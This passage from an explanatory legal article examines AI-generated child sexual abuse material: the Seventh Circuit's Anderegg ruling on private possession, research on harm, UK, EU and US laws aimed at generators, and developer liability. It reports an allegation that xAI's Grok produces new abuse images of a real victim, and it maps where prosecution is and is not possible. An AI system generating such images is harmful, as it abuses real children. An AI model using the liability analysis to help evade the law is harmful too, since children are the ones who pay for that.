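| Material | Making or distributing it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of a real child | Punishable | Punishable |
| Obscene images of an invented child | Punishable | Protected, at least in the Seventh Circuit |
| Sexual images of an invented child that are not obscene | Protected | Protected |
| Obscene images of adults | Punishable | Protected |

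Altered photographs of real children do not fit neatly into the table. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Court did not rule on them but remarked that they affect real children's interests and are closer to the images in *Ferber*. Most of the federal AI cases Pfefferkorn had seen by early 2025 involved such pictures.

### What the courts decided

In February 2025 the district court dismissed the possession count but refused to dismiss the others. Anderegg had argued that a right to keep obscene images should include a right to make them. The judge, James Peterson, replied that *Stanley* concerned only possession and that the Supreme Court had not extended it to production in the 55 years since.

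The government appealed, and on August 25, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), which law.co publishes in full. The court held that the possession part of the 2003 law is unconstitutional as applied to Anderegg, whom the government accuses of keeping obscene images of invented children at home. The law remains in force, and prosecutors can still use it against people in other circumstances. The decision binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

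The government had tried to distinguish the case from *Stanley* by pointing to interstate commerce. It planned to prove that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. If that were enough, almost no user of an open model could claim the protection of *Stanley*. The court answered that the interstate commerce element of the offence mainly gives Congress the power to legislate, and that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government conceded that the images could not be linked to any actual child.

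The protection is narrow, because a person must make or obtain an image before keeping it. Under the district court's ruling, the government can still punish someone for generating an obscene image of a child at home. Downloading one is also risky, because the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in a case that Harris (2009) describes that receiving such material over the internet counts as trafficking in commerce. The ruling therefore mainly helps people when prosecutors can show that they had an image but not that they made, received or shared it.

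Other prosecutions have continued. In June 2026 a federal jury in Springfield, Missouri, took about 50 minutes to convict a man of receiving child pornography and using an AI website to produce obscene images, according to the US Department of Justice (2026). In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), a third appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, upheld the use of the 2003 law against a man with drawn images. His lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, asked the Supreme Court to take the case in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). The Seaton and Anderegg rulings don't conflict, because Seaton's offence was possession with intent to distribute.

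The Seventh Circuit judges had "some misgivings" about following a 2002 decision, but said that only the Supreme Court could change it. Two of the three added that they would welcome its guidance. Commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, agreed. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, wrote in September that the scale of AI-generated material warranted reconsidering the reasons for the 2002 decision. In November, Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. Anderegg still faces the other three counts whatever happens to count 4, and the five-year minimum sentence for production and distribution still applies.

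### Harm without a depicted victim

The argument for protecting private possession rests on freedom of thought and on weak evidence of harm. If nobody was abused to make a picture and nobody else sees it, the state is punishing its owner for what the picture might lead them to do. In 2002 the Supreme Court said the government would need to show a much more direct connection between such images and child abuse. The Seventh Circuit found that the government had only repeated its earlier arguments.

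The judges reviewed the research and found it inconclusive. In a 2021 study, the US Sentencing Commission reported that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during their offence. The study covered people convicted of child pornography offences, and the figure doesn't show that viewing images caused their other conduct. In an earlier report, the commission said that most research did not find that viewing such material, without other risk factors, causes people to commit sex offences. None of this research shows that generated images are harmless, since most of it predates them.

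Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) take the opposing view in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material – What's the Harm?*, arguing that asking whether an image shows a real child misses much of the harm. Offenders use generated images to groom children, in addition to the extortion and the new images of past victims that the IWF has described. The images may also draw some people into offending by making such material easier to obtain, or weaken the restraint of people who are attracted to children but have not acted on it. Like the IWF, they warn against treating generated images as a safer substitute for photographs of abuse.

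Many of these harms are already punishable after Anderegg, because grooming a child with a generated image involves sending or showing it, and new images of a past victim depict a real person. The evidence is weakest for the remaining claim, that private viewing makes abuse more likely. Researchers cannot settle it with an experiment, and the offenders they know about may not be typical.

The government's argument about enforcement is that if generated images look like photographs, a defendant with photographs of real abuse can claim that a computer made them, and prosecutors may be unable to prove otherwise. This argument does not depend on how viewers behave. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2002 that such problems of proof might one day give the government a compelling reason to restrict some lawful images so that it can enforce the law against unlawful ones. But the majority held that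 the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

This argument has become much stronger since 2002, because even the IWF's trained analysts now struggle to tell the two apart. But it applies mainly to new pictures, since prosecutors can still identify older ones by matching them to known photographs of abuse. A law that covered only images that look like photographs, and not drawings, would also fit the enforcement problem better than the 2003 law does.

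Two of the Seventh Circuit judges raised another possibility that the government had not argued. Since training data has included abuse images, as LAION-5B did, demand for generated images might create demand for photographs to train models on. That would bring back the concern about markets in *Osborne*. Jankowicz (2026), an advocate who has been a target of sexual deepfakes, goes further in *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims*, arguing that making AI-generated CSAM necessarily "used" actual children.

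"Necessarily" is too strong, because a model can also produce such images by combining lawful subjects. The argument is much stronger for add-ons trained on pictures of known victims, so prosecutors who could show that a defendant had used one would have a much better case for applying *Osborne*.

### Laws that cover the tool

Obscenity law applies to a picture after someone has made it. Newer British and European laws can apply earlier, to the generator, while the American TAKE IT DOWN Act applies once a picture is published.

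| Law | Who is bound | Maximum penalty | Does it cover a general-purpose open model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence on CSAM image generators | Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies one | Five years in prison | No, unless someone has adapted it for CSAM |
| EU ban under the AI Act | Those who supply AI systems or use them professionally | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | An app built on one can be covered; bare weights are less clear |
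| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish or threaten to publish images; platforms that host them | Two years in prison for publishing images of adults, three for minors; civil penalties for platforms | No |

The British government introduced its offence in the Crime and Policing Bill in 2025. The offence covers anything made or adapted for creating CSAM, so it applies to a LoRA trained for that purpose even if the owner has never generated a picture. A platform that knowingly hosted such a file could be guilty of supplying it. The offence does not cover the developer of an ordinary base model merely because others can misuse the model.

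A file's purpose is easy to prove when its title or the forum where it appeared reveals it. It is harder to prove when someone owns one add-on for nudity and another for youthful faces, because each has lawful uses and only the combination is dangerous. Prosecutors might have to wait until there is an illegal picture, which they could prosecute without the new offence.

In November 2025, British ministers proposed a voluntary testing scheme that would let authorised developers and child-protection organisations check a base model directly instead of through methods such as Gaussian probing. The scheme would not require a developer to withhold a model that fails.

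The EU's ban on nudification apps began to apply on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the ban also covers AI-generated CSAM. Unlike the British offence, it protects adults as well as children. But the AI Act does not impose duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so each country's criminal law still governs people who generate images at home.

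The Act exempts much free and open-source software from its rules, but not systems that fall under its bans. It also distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model built into something people can use. A company that turns an open model into a nudification service for European customers is an obvious target of the ban, but a developer who publishes only the weights can argue that they have not supplied a system. The ban is too new for courts to have ruled on this argument.

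The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of a real person, including realistic fakes, without that person's consent. Making a picture and keeping it private is not an offence under the Act. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Civil-liberties groups object that the short deadline encourages platforms to delete lawful pictures without checking them.

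Like hash matching, the removal duty helps more against reposted pictures than against new ones from the same model. It also does not clearly apply to the model itself. A LoRA of an actress is not an intimate image, so she could not use the Act to have it taken down.

### Whether developers are responsible

None of the three laws clearly makes the developer of a general-purpose open model responsible for what users generate, but older criminal laws might. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examined this question under German law. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars separately considered hypothetical cases and then resolved their differences.

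Their basic case resembles the release of Stable Diffusion. A developer publishes a general-purpose model for download, and a user in Germany generates realistic CSAM with it. The user is the main offender, but the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting. Prosecutors would have to prove intent rather than carelessness, though intent in German law can include foreseeing a crime and accepting the risk. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so the defendant would be a researcher, an independent developer or a company's legal representative.

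Safeguards matter most in deciding whether a developer aided and abetted a crime. A developer who uses state-of-the-art protections that reduce the risk to a tolerable level is unlikely to have done so. If the protections are weak or absent, prosecutors may infer that the developer accepted the risk. For a downloadable model, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues judge the protections by the standards at the time of each download, not at publication. A model with good safeguards for 2022 could therefore fall short when someone downloads it in 2026, even if the developer has done nothing new. The researchers advise developers to prefer hosted models, which they can update or shut down.

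It is unclear what this standard would require of a developer who releases an open model. Users can undo most safeguards in a downloaded model, so even the best available protections may leave a substantial risk. A court could conclude that the developer had done everything possible, or that publishing the weights at all meant accepting the risk.

Banning CSAM in the terms of use would not protect a developer and could help to prove that the developer foresaw people using the model to make it. Developers therefore have a perverse reason to leave the ban out, although a court might infer the same knowledge from years of public reporting about misuse. Advertising a model as suitable for nudity could also help to prove intent, so the analysis is relevant to Chroma and other models that their makers promote as uncensored.

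When someone else has modified the model, liability shifts mainly to the last person who changed it, because the original developer is further removed from the crime. The original developer may still be liable, but this is harder to prove. By this reasoning, the makers of the add-ons would come under scrutiny before Stability AI in a case like Anderegg's.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against a provider of generative AI, and they acknowledge that other German lawyers might disagree with them. They compare the legal uncertainty to that of the early internet. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German business a two-year suspended sentence because customers had used the service to reach CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the next year, but providers did not get clear legal protection until 2007. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want lawmakers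 to settle the rules for AI sooner, and warn that current law may unintentionally criminalise researchers who share open models.

In the United States, a civil suit against xAI may test developers' responsibility first. A woman using the name Jane Doe sued in late August 2026, within days of the Anderegg ruling. As Jankowicz describes the complaint, an adult abused Doe when she was a preschooler, filmed it and distributed the recordings. Doe alleges that this material ended up in Grok and that Grok now produces new images of her abuse. Her lawyers say the Canadian Centre for Child Protection has identified such images.

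Her lawyers also say that xAI's terms allow it to train on public X posts and Grok's own pictures by default, so one abusive image could help produce others. They say that xAI's instructions to Grok did not restrict fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes, while competitors block sexual requests. These are one side's allegations. Even if Grok generated images of Doe, that would not prove that xAI had trained it on recordings of her abuse, because a user might have uploaded a picture of her. The lawsuit may allow her lawyers to obtain xAI's records and find out whether it did.

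Because the images allegedly depict a real victim, xAI cannot rely on the reasoning that protected Anderegg's possession. The company also ran the model itself and chose its instructions and safeguards. A developer that only publishes weights does none of this after release, so a victory for Doe would not show that such a developer is liable for what people generate at home.
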